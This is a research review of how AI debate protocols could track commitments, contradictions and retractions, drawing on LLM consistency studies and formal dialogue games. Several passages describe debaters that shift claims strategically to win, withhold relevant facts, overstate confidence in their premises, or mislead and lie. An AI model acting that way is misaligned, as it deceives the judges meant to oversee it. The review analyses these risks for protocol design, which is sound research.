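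A third model audits the narrator using a ledger of facts. It adds each new fact that the narrator establishes and marks outdated facts as negated instead of deleting them, so the ledger also preserves the history of the story. If the narrator says that a door is locked and later lets someone walk through it without explanation, the auditor records a fact conflict and the story ends. The story also ends if the narrator breaks a fixed plot rule or ignores what the player did. Ma and colleagues call the plot rules "commitments", but the facts in the ledger are closer to commitments in dialogue theory, because the narrator takes on most of them by asserting them.

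Six models were tested on 100 stories each. The best, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its stories. Kimi-K2.5 lasted fewer than three turns on average. Fact conflicts were the most common problem, appearing in 40% of GPT-5.2's stories and 68% of Qwen3-235B's. When human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini, they disputed only four of the fact conflicts.

If GPT-5.2's risk of failure were the same on every turn, a 42% survival rate after 20 turns would mean about a 4% chance of failing on each turn. A debater with three turns would have about a 12% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.42^(3/20) ≈ 0.12). This is only a rough guide to debates, because a narrator has to invent an entire world while a player attacks it, and the figure includes failures other than self-contradiction.

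Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player to find out how much the hostile one mattered. The average story lasted 46 turns instead of 22. Fact conflicts occurred in 56% of stories, compared with 60% with the hostile player, but because the stories were longer, the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.2 per 100 turns. Pressure from the player roughly doubled the rate of contradictions, but many occurred without it.

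Giving the narrator a memory only partly helped. HiAgent, a system that summarises earlier parts of a task for the model, reduced violations of plot rules from 26% of stories to 4%. The share with fact conflicts barely changed, at 59%, though the stories were somewhat longer. The narrator also ignored the player's actions in 38% of stories, up from 13%, perhaps because the summaries left out details. Giving a debater a summary of its commitments could cause the same problem.

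### Hidden targets that change

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice that the model keeps to itself, unlike the narrator's facts, which are in the transcript. In the paper's guessing games, a model sees ten numbers or ten other items, secretly picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model there which item it picked, so the question never appears in the main game.

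GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the game with other items. Across all models and both games, the rate ranged from 11% to 100%, and nearly every playthrough had at least one change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's target changed on every turn in the number game but on only 12% of turns in the other. The targets kept changing unless the researchers put the model's choice into the conversation, which is a reason to keep a debater's commitments in its context.

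GPT-4o's target kept changing, but its answers never visibly contradicted each other because each new target still fitted its earlier answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of number games and 41% of the other games. These figures should be read with some caution because Luo and colleagues define the measure as the share of games without a contradiction but discuss it as the share with one. The figures here follow the second reading. The sample also seems small, since the percentages suggest only about 20 number games per model.

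In a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, one training method cut target changes from 37% to 14% of turns, but every game still contained a contradiction. Another method cut the share of games with a contradiction from 100% to 14%, but only reduced target changes to 32% of turns. A commitment store would detect the contradictions but not the target changes.

This may be a problem for cross-examination, which works much like Luo and colleagues' side question. If an honest debater hasn't worked out some detail of its argument, its copies may disagree about that detail, which could make the debater look dishonest.

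In most tests, a model might also change its answer because it has since solved the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, then testing whether the model's belief stays the same as the text continues. Increasing model size alone did not make beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. As in the guessing games, a model with steadier beliefs did not necessarily produce more consistent text.

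### Giving way to persuasion

Models also change their answers when someone argues with them. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave nine models, most of them from 2024, multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. They then spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had answered correctly, or for the right one if it hadn't. After each turn they asked the question again, but kept this check out of the conversation history.

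On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, abandoned 97%. Across both kinds of question, even merely repeating the wrong answer made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini change 32% of their correct answers, compared with 41% for arguments that cited evidence. In three families of open models that Tan and colleagues compared, the later version was persuaded more often on safety questions than the earlier one, though newer models may still be harder to persuade in general.

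Giving way is sometimes the right response. GPT-4o accepted 85% of valid corrections on the knowledge questions. On safety questions it was much less likely to change its answer, whether it was right or wrong, abandoning 12% of its correct answers and accepting 26% of valid corrections. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* suggests, as a minimum standard, that a model should not defer more often when it is confident than when it is unsure.

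Tan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist misleading arguments. On knowledge questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 97% to 7%, but the share of valid corrections it accepted also fell, from 99% to 14%. A ban on conceding could have a similar effect in debates. It would prevent a debater from being talked out of a true claim, but the debater would also keep defending a false claim after its opponent had refuted it.

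### Telling the causes apart

Each of these experiments can separate some of the causes of inconsistency but not others:

| Study | What its design can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Nguyen | Private estimates from public bets | Whether debaters change their claims about the topic |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | Choosing a side to suit the judge from choosing it by prior belief | Shifts after the debate has started |
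| Ma and colleagues | Contradictions under pressure from those without it | Whether the unpressured ones are lapses or drift |
| Luo and colleagues | Hidden drift from visible contradiction | Changes made in order to win |
| Tsujimura and colleagues | Inconsistency from inability to solve the problem | Yielding and strategy |
| Tan and colleagues | Yielding to bad arguments from accepting good ones | How often a model would change its answer if simply asked again |

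The main gap in the research is strategic shifting during a debate, which is also the behaviour that most concerns designers of debate. Researchers could test for it by showing debaters a list of their own earlier claims. Accidental contradictions should become rarer when debaters can see the list, but a debater that shifts to win has no reason to stop unless the judge can see it too.

Researchers could also compare the two sides of each debate. If most contradictions are lapses, debaters defending true answers should contradict themselves about as often as those defending false ones. If debaters on the false side do so more often, the cause could be either strategy or the difficulty of keeping a false story coherent. Researchers could start with the data Carro and colleagues published from their 2026 experiments, which always set a true statement against a false one, but they would need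 to label the contradictions themselves.

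## How do persuasion rules handle contradiction and retraction?

Some formal dialogue systems forbid any move that would make the speaker's commitment store inconsistent. Others allow the move but let the opponent make a resolution demand, which the speaker must answer by clearing up the conflict. A few have neither rule, so the opponent can only exploit the contradiction in argument. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, still gives the ban and the resolution demand as his two examples of rules that keep a speaker's commitments consistent.

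Each approach also needs rules about retraction. Speakers who can withdraw anything at any time can get out of any contradiction by dropping one of the claims, but a ban on withdrawal would force honest speakers to keep defending their mistakes.

### Hamblin's game

The game in Hamblin's *Fallacies* has two players, White and Black. They can make a statement, withdraw one by saying "no commitment", ask a question, ask for reasons, or make a resolution demand. A statement goes into the speaker's commitment store, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer's next move rejects it or asks for reasons. A player can answer "Why A?" by denying A, by withdrawing it, or by giving a reason B together with "if B then A".

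Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, point out that these stores are finite. Elsewhere they had used another idea of commitment, in which people are committed to everything that follows from any of their beliefs. A store of that kind is infinite unless it is empty, so nobody could write it down.

In Hamblin's system, a player can be committed to both A and not-A. The opponent can then say "Resolve A", and the player must withdraw one of them. This works for explicit contradictions but not for conflicts that depend on an inference. Suppose a player is committed to p, "if p then q" and not-q. The player can answer "Resolve q" with "no commitment q", which changes nothing because q was never in the player's commitment store.

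### Mackenzie's DC

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, built on Hamblin's work to study arguments that assume what they are supposed to prove. "Non-cumulative" means that players can withdraw commitments as well as add them. Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, give the rules of his system, DC, with amendments that Moore made for a computer tutor:

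| Move | Effect on the stores | Legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| State P | Adds P to both stores; if P answers "Why Q?", also adds "if P then Q" to both | Any move the other rules allow |
| Ask whether P | None | P, not-P, or "no commitment P" |
| Ask "Why P?" | Adds P to the hearer's store; removes P from the speaker's store and records the challenge there | Withdraw P, give a reason the challenger is not challenging, or make a resolution demand |
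| Withdraw P | Removes P from the speaker's store | Any move the other rules allow |
| Demand a resolution | None | Withdraw one of the conflicting statements, or affirm the disputed consequence |

A player may make a resolution demand in only two situations:

- The hearer is committed to statements that are immediately inconsistent.
- The hearer withdraws or challenges an immediate consequence of their own commitments.

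In the second situation, the hearer has accepted p and "if p then q" but refuses to accept q, which is not an outright contradiction. They must either affirm q or withdraw one of the statements that together imply it.

"Immediate" limits how far a demand can reach. Prakken explains it as a restricted logic for reasoners with limited resources, in which p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" immediately imply q but not r. A player committed to all three can therefore deny r without facing a demand. The opponent can close the gap by asking whether q is true, because every legal answer opens the way to a demand:

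- "Yes" adds q, which together with "if q then r" immediately implies r, and the player has denied r.
- "No" conflicts with p and "if p then q".
- "No commitment" withdraws an immediate consequence of p and "if p then q".

A longer chain takes more questions. The opponent has to find the chain, but a judge can then check it one link at a time without working out all the consequences of what a debater has said.

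Apart from these required replies, DC does little to keep players on the subject. Prakken gives an example of a legal dialogue in which Wilma claims p, Bob claims q, Wilma asks whether r is true, Bob says that it isn't, and Wilma retracts s. A debater who wanted to avoid a difficult point could keep making new claims until the opponent asked a question, challenged something or made a resolution demand.

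### False contradictions in DC

The weakest part of DC is its assumption that silence means consent. Each statement commits the hearer as well as the speaker, until the hearer withdraws or challenges it. Yuan and colleagues tested the consequences by having two programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment. The programs chose their moves at random, which helps expose flaws in the rules but is not a reliable way to estimate how often sensible debaters would encounter them. The researchers judged 19 of the 258 legal moves fallacious. A referee program enforced the rules, and the researchers judged 24 of its 35 interventions inappropriate.

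In one debate, Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable, and Chris replied that it was not. Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in Chris's store. Chris had never called capital punishment acceptable, but Simon's statement had entered Chris's store automatically. Yuan and colleagues class this as a straw man, because Simon was attacking a position that Chris did not hold.

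Another rule stopped players from stating anything that was already in both stores. When Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment was acceptable, "yes" and "no" were each already in both stores, and the referee rejected Chris's answer four times. His only legal answer was that he wasn't sure, so the rules forced him to retract the statement Simon had asked about when he was trying to answer the question.

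These faults would matter in AI debate. A debater limited to 100 words per turn, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, can't reply to everything its opponent says. If silence meant consent, its commitment store would soon contain claims it had never accepted, and the judge would see contradictions the debater had never made.

### What DE changed

Yuan and colleagues designed DE to fix these problems. It keeps DC's moves but divides each store into two lists. The assertion list contains what the player has said, including "yes" answers to questions. The concession list contains what the opponent has said and the player has not objected to. The main changes to the rules are:

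- When a player states P, not-P disappears from that player's concession list.
- A player can ask "Why P?" only if P is on the other player's assertion list.
- A player can repeat something in both stores to answer a question or a challenge.
- A reason given in reply to "Why P?" must be acceptable to the challenger. It must be in the challenger's store, follow from it in one step, or be new to it.

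The first change removes the false contradiction between Simon and Chris, because it deletes "acceptable" from Chris's concession list as soon as he says "not acceptable". But it can hide a real change of position. If a debater tacitly accepts its opponent's claim for three turns and then denies it, the rule deletes the old commitment without requiring a retraction, and only the store's history would show the change. If the debater had said "yes" to the claim, the claim would be on its assertion list and the contradiction would remain.

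Yuan and colleagues found no illegitimate challenges or question-begging among the 146 legal moves in three DE debates, but some resolution demands were still unfair. For example, after Chris replied that capital punishment was not acceptable, his statement went into Simon's concession list, next to Simon's assertion that it was acceptable. Chris could then accuse Simon of contradicting himself.

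They suggest allowing resolution demands only about assertions. That would protect players from demands based on their opponents' words, but it would also exempt anything a player had accepted only by silence. An explicit "yes" would still count as an assertion, since DE has no separate move for conceding a point, so the player would have to defend the point if challenged.

A player also needs a way to decide what to give up when an opponent makes a resolution demand. *Assessing debate strategies via computational agents* describes a computer that debates students under DE. If the computer is committed to both P and not-P, it withdraws the one with fewer supporting statements in its store. If it has accepted Q and "if Q then P" but refused to accept P, it accepts P. These rules make the computer consistent, but counting supporting statements doesn't show which of two claims is true.

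### Permissive persuasion dialogue

Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* defines two systems. The permissive one, PPD, is for arguments about substantive questions. Players begin with declared assertions and concessions. On their first turn, each player concedes or challenges each of the other's assertions. After that, they must reply to everything in the other's last turn except concessions. They can challenge statements, give arguments, concede, ask questions and make resolution demands. They can also retract, using one move for assertions and another for concessions.

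In PPD, the same statement can be both a concession and an assertion. In an example from Prakken, White concedes j but doesn't have to defend it until White uses it as a premise in an argument.

Three rules deal with conflicts:

- A player can demand that the other resolve two inconsistent commitments.
- If a player's commitments imply one of the other's assertions, the player must either concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it.
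- A retraction is legal only if the player's remaining commitments no longer imply the retracted statement.

The second rule can force a decision before anyone has contradicted themselves. In Prakken's example, White has asserted a. Black has conceded f and has used j as a premise. White argues for a from f and j, and Black accepts that f and j together imply a. In the same turn, Black must concede a or withdraw a commitment, and Black withdraws f. White's argument uses only Black's own commitments, so Black can reject its conclusion only by openly changing position.

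The third rule prevents an empty retraction. If a speaker has accepted p, "if p then q" and q, withdrawing q alone would achieve nothing, because the other two still imply q.

PPD also gives each player dark-side commitments, which are hidden commitments that people bring to a discussion, often unknowingly, and that stay fixed throughout. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, connects them with the "maieutic" function of dialogue, its ability to reveal unstated views.

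Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his account because they are hard to model computationally. A referee also can't check whether a player is respecting a commitment that nobody has stated. Cross-examination in AI debate comes close to drawing these commitments out. But a dark-side commitment is supposed to stay the same, and the models' secret choices in Luo and colleagues' guessing games often changed, so a model may have no fixed commitment to reveal on some points.

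### Rigorous persuasion dialogue

Walton and Krabbe's second system, RPD, is for working out what a player's concessions imply. It resembles Paul Lorenzen's dialogue logic, in which rules of attack and defence give words such as "if" and "and" their meaning. Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) describes the aim of such a game as finding out whether a statement follows from a given set of statements.

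In a rigorous dialogue, the concessions stay fixed. Suppose Olga has conceded p and "if p then q", and Paul is defending q. He attacks "if p then q" by stating p. Olga has already conceded p, so she has to answer with q, and Paul can then defend q by pointing out that she has said it. Olga loses, because she can't take back p even if she regrets conceding it. Paul's win shows that q follows from her concessions, but not whether she was right to make them.

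### Prakken's framework

Prakken builds his 2005 framework around replies. Each move after the first must attack or surrender to a particular earlier move by the other player:

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ |
| why φ | φ since S | retract φ |
| φ since S | Challenge one of the reasons, or give an argument that defeats this one | Concede a reason, or in some cases φ |
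| concede φ, retract φ | None | None |

These replies determine who is winning at any point. An unanswered challenge counts against the player who made the claim. Once that player gives a reason, the burden moves back to the challenger. Players can return to earlier moves and try a different reply, or postpone an answer that may not matter in the end.

In the basic version, which Prakken calls liberal, commitments do not affect which moves are legal, so a player can accept a statement in one part of the dialogue and deny it in another. Prakken also considers two optional rules. One forbids any move that would leave the speaker's commitments inconsistent. The other forbids players from asking "why φ" when their own commitments imply φ.

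The second optional rule can partly replace a resolution demand. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an opponent can use a player's inconsistent commitments to build an argument against whatever the player says. The player can't challenge the premises without first retracting one of them. Prakken also describes a more explicit version of this tactic, in which a player asks for reasons for something that follows from their own commitments and the opponent answers, in effect, "you said it yourself". The player can reject this answer only if their commitments no longer include all of its premises.

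The reply structure requires every move to name its target, which makes it harder to expose inconsistency. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday. She says yes to both, and the prosecutor asks whether students aren't all away in the summer. The first two questions don't attack anything she has said, so they aren't allowed under the reply structure. DC and PPD allow such questions, but they also allow irrelevant ones.

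### One contradiction under different rules

Suppose Paul wants Olga to buy his car. He says it has an airbag, then says any car with an airbag is safe, and she agrees each time. A few turns later, she says she should not buy the car because it is not safe. If p is "the car has an airbag" and q is "the car is safe", Olga has accepted p and "if p then q", then denied q.

Under DC, Olga's denial is legal. Paul can demand a resolution at once, because q follows from her other commitments in one step. She must then withdraw p, "if p then q" or not-q. DC also adds her denial to Paul's store, where it conflicts with p and "if p then q". Unless he withdraws or challenges it, Olga can make the same demand of him, although he has never said that the car is unsafe.

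DE gives the same result if Olga agreed by saying "yes". When resolution demands are limited to assertions, Paul can still make his demand, but Olga can no longer use her own denial against him. If she had stayed silent about his statements instead of agreeing, Paul could not make his demand either.

Under PPD, Olga may never reach the point of denying that the car is safe. If Paul has asserted that it is safe, then as soon as she has accepted both of his reasons, she must either concede that the car is safe or withdraw her acceptance of one reason in the same turn. If he has not asserted it, she can later use "not safe" as a premise, and he can demand a resolution.

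Under Prakken's basic rules, Olga may argue "I should not buy it, since it is not safe", and she does not have to explain how this fits with what she said before. Paul can challenge the premise or argue against it from her own concessions. If the rules also forbid inconsistency, her argument is illegal.

She then has little chance to correct herself. In Prakken's table, a retraction can only be a reply to a challenge, and nobody can challenge a concession. To retract p or "if p then q", Olga would have to use it as a reason in an argument of her own, and Paul would have to challenge it. If he is still committed to both, the rule against challenging one's own commitments would stop him, and her careless concession may be permanent.

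### When "if" means "usually"

Olga contradicts herself only if she agreed that every car with an airbag is safe. If she meant only that such cars are usually safe, she can accept both of Paul's reasons and still say that this car is unsafe because it is very fast.

Prakken illustrates the point with an argument about whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. One speaker says newspapers may not publish private information without the person's consent. The other accepts this principle and agrees that the politician has refused consent, but says the newspapers may still publish because he is a cabinet minister and the illness might affect his work. In classical logic, she would have to reject one of the first speaker's premises. In the kind of logic Prakken uses, she can accept both, because the principle can be a rule of thumb to which this case is an exception.

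PPD doesn't allow for such exceptions. When Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag, Olga must concede or challenge the unstated premise "if it has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes both this premise and that the car has an airbag, she has to concede that the car is safe or take something back. Prakken concludes that PPD can't naturally represent the original argument between Paul and Olga.

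A program that read every "if" as strict would therefore report contradictions where a debater had only pointed out an exception. If it read every "if" as "usually", a debater caught in a contradiction could always say that it had an exception in mind. The opponent could prevent this by asking, when the debater first accepts a rule, whether the rule has exceptions. The answer would then be in the store before either side knew whether it would need an exception.

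### The dispute over retraction

The main argument against free retraction is that it lets speakers avoid defeat. Prakken, drawing on Walton and Krabbe, notes that a player in trouble can always retreat and try something else, so the disagreement never gets resolved. People may be cooperative enough to make strict rules unnecessary, but he expects self-interested software to "explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". A debater trained to win fits this description. If it could withdraw claims without penalty, it could try one false argument after another until its opponent failed to answer one.

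Retraction can also be incomplete. Under Prakken's basic rules, a player who has used a reason in one part of a dialogue may retract it in another. If the opponent then challenges the reason where it was used, the player can still defend it. Prakken suggests barring players from arguing for claims they are no longer committed to, or from recommitting to claims they have retracted. A commitment store that covers the whole dialogue would make either rule easy to enforce.

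But persuasion is impossible if nobody can change position. Pragma-dialectics is a theory that divides an ideal discussion into stages. In *Commentary on Erik C.W. Krabbe*, Godden observes that retraction seems to be the only type of move in its concluding stage, where either one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubt. This argument has less force for AI debate, where a judge ends the disagreement by picking a winner, but an honest debater still needs a way to withdraw mistaken claims.

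Speakers can also take on commitments they never meant to accept. Walton discusses the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" A plain "yes" or "no" implies that the person used to cheat. A skilled opponent could use such questions to add false commitments to an honest debater's store, and the debater would need a way to remove them.

A strict consistency rule can even defeat a speaker with the better argument. Prakken shows this with an abstract dialogue that might go as follows in everyday terms. Paul says that his car is safe because the brakes are good and the airbag works. He says the brakes are good because a mechanic checked the car. When Olga questions this, he gives another reason, that the car passed its annual inspection. Olga then argues that the airbag doesn't work because no mechanic ever checked the car.

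Paul wants to reply that the airbag may still work even if no mechanic checked it, since the car passed its inspection. The consistency rule forbids this reply because it uses "no mechanic checked the car" as a premise while Paul is still committed to the opposite. In the versions of the framework that allow only relevant moves, Paul loses because he can't retract his remark about the mechanic before replying. He has already given a second reason for trusting the brakes, so his case no longer needs the remark, and retracting it would not affect who is winning.

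The example supports open retraction more than tolerating contradictions. If Paul could say "I take back what I said about the mechanic", he could make his reply and remain consistent. The problem arises because the rules forbid inconsistency but also make it hard to withdraw the statement that causes it.

### Ways to limit retraction

Dialogue rules can discourage careless claims by restricting when speakers may retract them. Prakken calls commitments in his framework "sticky" because a player can withdraw a claim or premise only after it is challenged. He also suggests a stricter version, in which players could retract a challenged claim only after they had defended it and that defence had been attacked. This would stop players from dropping a claim as soon as it was challenged, but it would also make an honest debater defend a claim it already knew was wrong.

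*Nevermind* (2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to change the shared context of a conversation, so the other side can reject it. An opponent with a good reason could then hold a speaker to an earlier statement. But in a zero-sum debate, the opponent would have an incentive to reject every retraction, so the judge would probably have to decide which ones to allow.

Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* combines Lorenzen's strict approach with the more permissive one that began with Hamblin by using different rules in different parts of a dialogue. Most of the dialogue is permissive. Speakers can retract a commitment, but they must also withdraw enough of their other commitments to make the retraction effective. When speakers disagree about what someone's concessions imply, they can switch to a rigorous dialogue in which those concessions stay fixed. Once they have an answer, they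 return to the permissive dialogue, where the speaker who made the concessions can accept the result or openly withdraw a concession.

If Olga disputed that her concessions implied the car was safe, she and Paul would first settle whether they did, keeping the concessions fixed. She could then retract her concession that every car with an airbag is safe. She could not retract it before they had settled this, or keep it while denying what it implied. An honest speaker can therefore correct a mistake, and everyone can see which statement the speaker retracted and what it had implied.

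The systems compare as follows:

| System | Move that makes the speaker's store inconsistent | What the opponent can do | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin's game | Allowed | Demand a choice between a statement and its negation | Free, except for logical axioms |
| DC | Allowed | Demand a resolution if the conflict is immediate | Free, but withdrawing an immediate consequence of other commitments permits a demand |
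| DE | Allowed, but stating P deletes a silent concession of not-P | As in DC | As in DC |
| PPD | Allowed, but a speaker whose commitments imply an opponent's assertion must concede it or retract | Demand a resolution | Allowed if the remaining commitments no longer imply the statement |
| RPD | Concessions stay fixed and count against the speaker | Win by showing what the concessions imply | Not allowed |
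| Prakken's basic rules | Left alone | Challenge the statement or argue from the speaker's own commitments | Only in reply to a challenge |
| Prakken's rules with the consistency rule | Forbidden | Nothing further needed | Only in reply to a challenge |

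## How do inquiry rules differ, and which set suits AI debate?

An inquiry starts from a question that none of the participants can answer alone. They pool what they know until they find an answer or have nothing left to add. Nobody has a side to defend, so they can work through a contradiction instead of using it against the participant who made it. Some inquiry systems have been proven to lead participants to the conclusion best supported by everything they know between them. But the proofs assume that nobody withholds information, and a debater that wants to win often has a reason to withhold it.

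### Black and Hunter's system

*An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) gives rules for two cooperating software agents, intended for use in medicine. In an argument inquiry, the agents try to build an argument that neither could build alone. In a warrant inquiry, they find out whether an argument survives all the objections they can raise between them.

The logic comes from *Defeasible Logic Programming*, in which García and Simari count a claim as warranted if an undefeated argument supports it. Black and Hunter treat every belief as defeasible, meaning that a better-supported one can override it. A belief is a pair (φ, L), where φ is a fact or an if-then rule and L is its preference level. A lower L means more trust, so an established clinical guideline would have a lower L than the result of a small trial.

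An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which its claim follows. It is as strong as its least trusted belief. One argument attacks another by contradicting its claim or something it relies on, and the attack succeeds if the attacker is at least as strong as the part it attacks. The agents arrange their arguments in a tree, with the original argument at the root and each argument's successful attackers directly beneath it. An argument stands unless an argument directly beneath it stands.

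Other restrictions keep the agents from arguing in circles. On any branch of the tree, the arguments supporting the root must be consistent with each other, and so must the arguments against it. This rule applies to the arguments on a branch rather than to each speaker, so one agent can contribute to both sides.

There are only three moves:

| Move | What it does | Effect on the speaker's store |
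|---|---|---|
| open | Starts a warrant inquiry about a claim, or an argument inquiry about a rule | None |
| assert | Gives an argument | Adds the argument's premises |
| close | Proposes to end the current dialogue, which ends when both agents close in succession | None |

Without a move for retraction, the stores can only grow. Black and Hunter mention that a negotiation might need one.

Each argument inquiry also has a query store, which lists what the agents are looking for. If an agent opens an inquiry into the rule "if a and b, then c", the query store contains a, b and c. The agents may then only assert arguments for these items or open further inquiries into rules that would establish one of them. In a warrant inquiry, an agent may assert an argument only if it is the first one for the topic or would change the tree. These limits prevent the irrelevant claims that DC allows.

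Most dialogue systems define the legal moves and let the participants choose among them. Black and Hunter also give the agents a strategy, which they call exhaustive. An agent asserts a legal argument if it can build one from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. If it can't, it opens an inquiry into a relevant rule that it believes. It moves to close the dialogue only when it can do neither.

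### A two-agent example

One of Black and Hunter's examples is about whether a patient should have a mammogram. The medical rules are only illustrative. The patient's agent has three facts: she has breast pain (level 1), the pain is non-cyclical (level 1) and she is pregnant (level 2). The surgeon's agent has one rule that recommends a mammogram for non-cyclical breast pain (level 3) and another that advises against a mammogram in pregnancy (level 1).

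Leaving out most of the close moves, the dialogue goes as follows:

| Move | Added to the patient's agent's store | Added to the surgeon's agent's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry into "mammogram" | – | – |
| 2. It opens an argument inquiry into the pain rule; the query store lists pain, non-cyclical and mammogram | – | – |
| 3. The patient's agent asserts pain | pain | – |
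| 4. The patient's agent asserts non-cyclical | non-cyclical | – |
| 5. The surgeon's agent argues for a mammogram | – | pain; non-cyclical; pain rule |
| 6. It opens an argument inquiry into the pregnancy rule; the query store lists pregnant and no mammogram | – | – |
| 7. The patient's agent asserts pregnant | pregnant | – |
| 8. The surgeon's agent argues against a mammogram | – | pregnant; pregnancy rule |
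| 9. Both agents close | – | – |

The argument for a mammogram has level 3, because its least trusted belief is the pain rule. The argument against has level 2, because of the pregnancy fact, so it wins. Neither agent could have worked this out alone, since one had no rules and the other had no facts about the patient.

The surgeon's agent argued for both answers, so its commitment store now supports both. In another of Black and Hunter's examples, an agent's store ends up containing d and not-d, as well as e and not-e. Under DC, the other speaker could demand that the agent resolve these contradictions. In an inquiry, the agent behaves correctly, because its job is to report all the relevant evidence, and the tree is then used to determine which side is stronger. A program that searched these stores for contradictions would wrongly flag an honest participant.

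### What the proofs guarantee

Black and Hunter compare each dialogue's outcome with what a single agent would conclude from both agents' combined beliefs, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. The outcome of an argument inquiry is every argument for an item in the query store that the agents can build from C₁ ∪ C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are their commitment stores when the dialogue ends.

The dialogue is sound, meaning that every argument in the outcome could be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, because agents assert only what they believe or what the other has already asserted, so C₁ ∪ C₂ never contains anything outside Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. It is complete, meaning that the outcome includes every argument that could be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ for a query-store item, because an agent may not close while it still has a relevant argument to assert or a relevant rule to open. The dialogue always ends, since the agents have finitely many beliefs and can't repeat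 moves.

Black and Hunter prove that, in a warrant inquiry, the tree built from the stores is identical to the tree built from the combined beliefs, so the root argument has the same status in both. However, the root is always the first argument anyone asserts for the topic. If it fails, the outcome is empty, even though another argument for the same claim might have succeeded.

The proofs no longer hold if an agent stops following the exhaustive strategy, and a commitment store can't reveal a fact that an agent never mentions. If the patient's agent didn't mention her pregnancy, for example, nobody could build the argument against a mammogram, and the inquiry would conclude that she should have one. The agent would have said nothing false, and its commitment store would contain only "pain" and "non-cyclical", which are consistent.

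If the agents withhold beliefs but invent none, an argument inquiry remains sound, although it may miss some arguments. A warrant inquiry can also become unsound, because a single missing objection can make a bad argument look good. The agents also accept each other's preference levels without question, but a debater would have an incentive to present all its own premises as level 1.

Even with full disclosure, the combined beliefs may be wrong. Black and Hunter also point out that giving both agents' beliefs equal weight may be a mistake, as when a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant.

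### Inquiries that miss an available proof

In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) show how an inquiry can fail even when both agents cooperate. Their agents can assert, accept, challenge and question statements, but not retract them. The moves derive from DC, although an assertion enters only the speaker's commitment store.

In the simpler inquiry protocol, two agents work backwards from a statement p. The first offers a rule such as "if q then p". A second agent that accepts the rule must then supply q or a rule that would establish q, and they continue in turns. Suppose the first agent has the rules "if q then p" and "if r then p", and the second has only the fact r. Together they can prove p. But if the first agent starts with "if q then p", the second has nothing to add and the inquiry fails.

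Parsons and colleagues wrote a second protocol in which agents can offer several rules at once and pass when they have nothing to say. It solves this case but still can't guarantee a proof, because an agent may know a crucial step but have no chance to state it at the right point. Black and Hunter's agents avoid this problem by opening an inquiry into every relevant rule.

Completeness can also take a lot of computation. Parsons and colleagues prove that in ordinary propositional logic, just deciding whether a set of beliefs contains an argument for a claim is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so believed to be harder than any problem in NP. They suggest using more restricted languages in which proofs are easier to find.

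### When one agent can mislead another

Parsons and colleagues also study how strict agents are about what they say and what they believe. Each agent has an assertion attitude and an acceptance attitude, which apply one of three tests to a statement p:

| Test | Attitude if the agent requires it before asserting p | Attitude if the agent requires it before accepting p |
|---|---|---|
| It has an argument for p | Confident | Credulous |
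| It has an argument for p and no stronger one for not-p | Careful | Cautious |
| It has an acceptable argument for p | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

An argument is acceptable if it withstands every attack, because it is stronger than the attacker or because another argument defeats the attacker.

Parsons and colleagues say that an agent misleads another when it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. An agent can't do this if it applies the same test to its own statements as to other agents' statements. Agents that are both careful and cautious, or both thoughtful and skeptical, therefore can't mislead others in this sense. A confident agent that is cautious about what it accepts may mislead others, because it can assert p while it has a stronger argument for not-p. Parsons and colleagues add that no combination of attitudes stops an agent from lying if it has a strong enough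 reason.

A debater with an assigned answer has to behave like a confident agent. It must argue for the answer as long as it can find an argument, even if it has a better one for the other side. A skeptical judge is only a partial defence, because it compares the claim with what it already knows, and in AI debate it knows less than the debaters and may not have the counterargument. The opposing debater is there to supply it, which is a reason to keep an opponent in the protocol instead of relying on a careful judge and cooperative advisers.

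### Stores that belong to the group

Two other inquiry systems record what the participants have established together as well as what each has said.

McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *Risk Agoras*, describe a system for scientific disputes about whether a chemical causes cancer. They treat science as a conversation between investigators, nature and a skeptical scientific community. Nature can't speak, so the community fills in a commitment store on nature's behalf. For each statement, fixed rules determine the label:

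| Label in nature's store | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the statement |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument |
| Plausible | Somebody has given a consistent argument |
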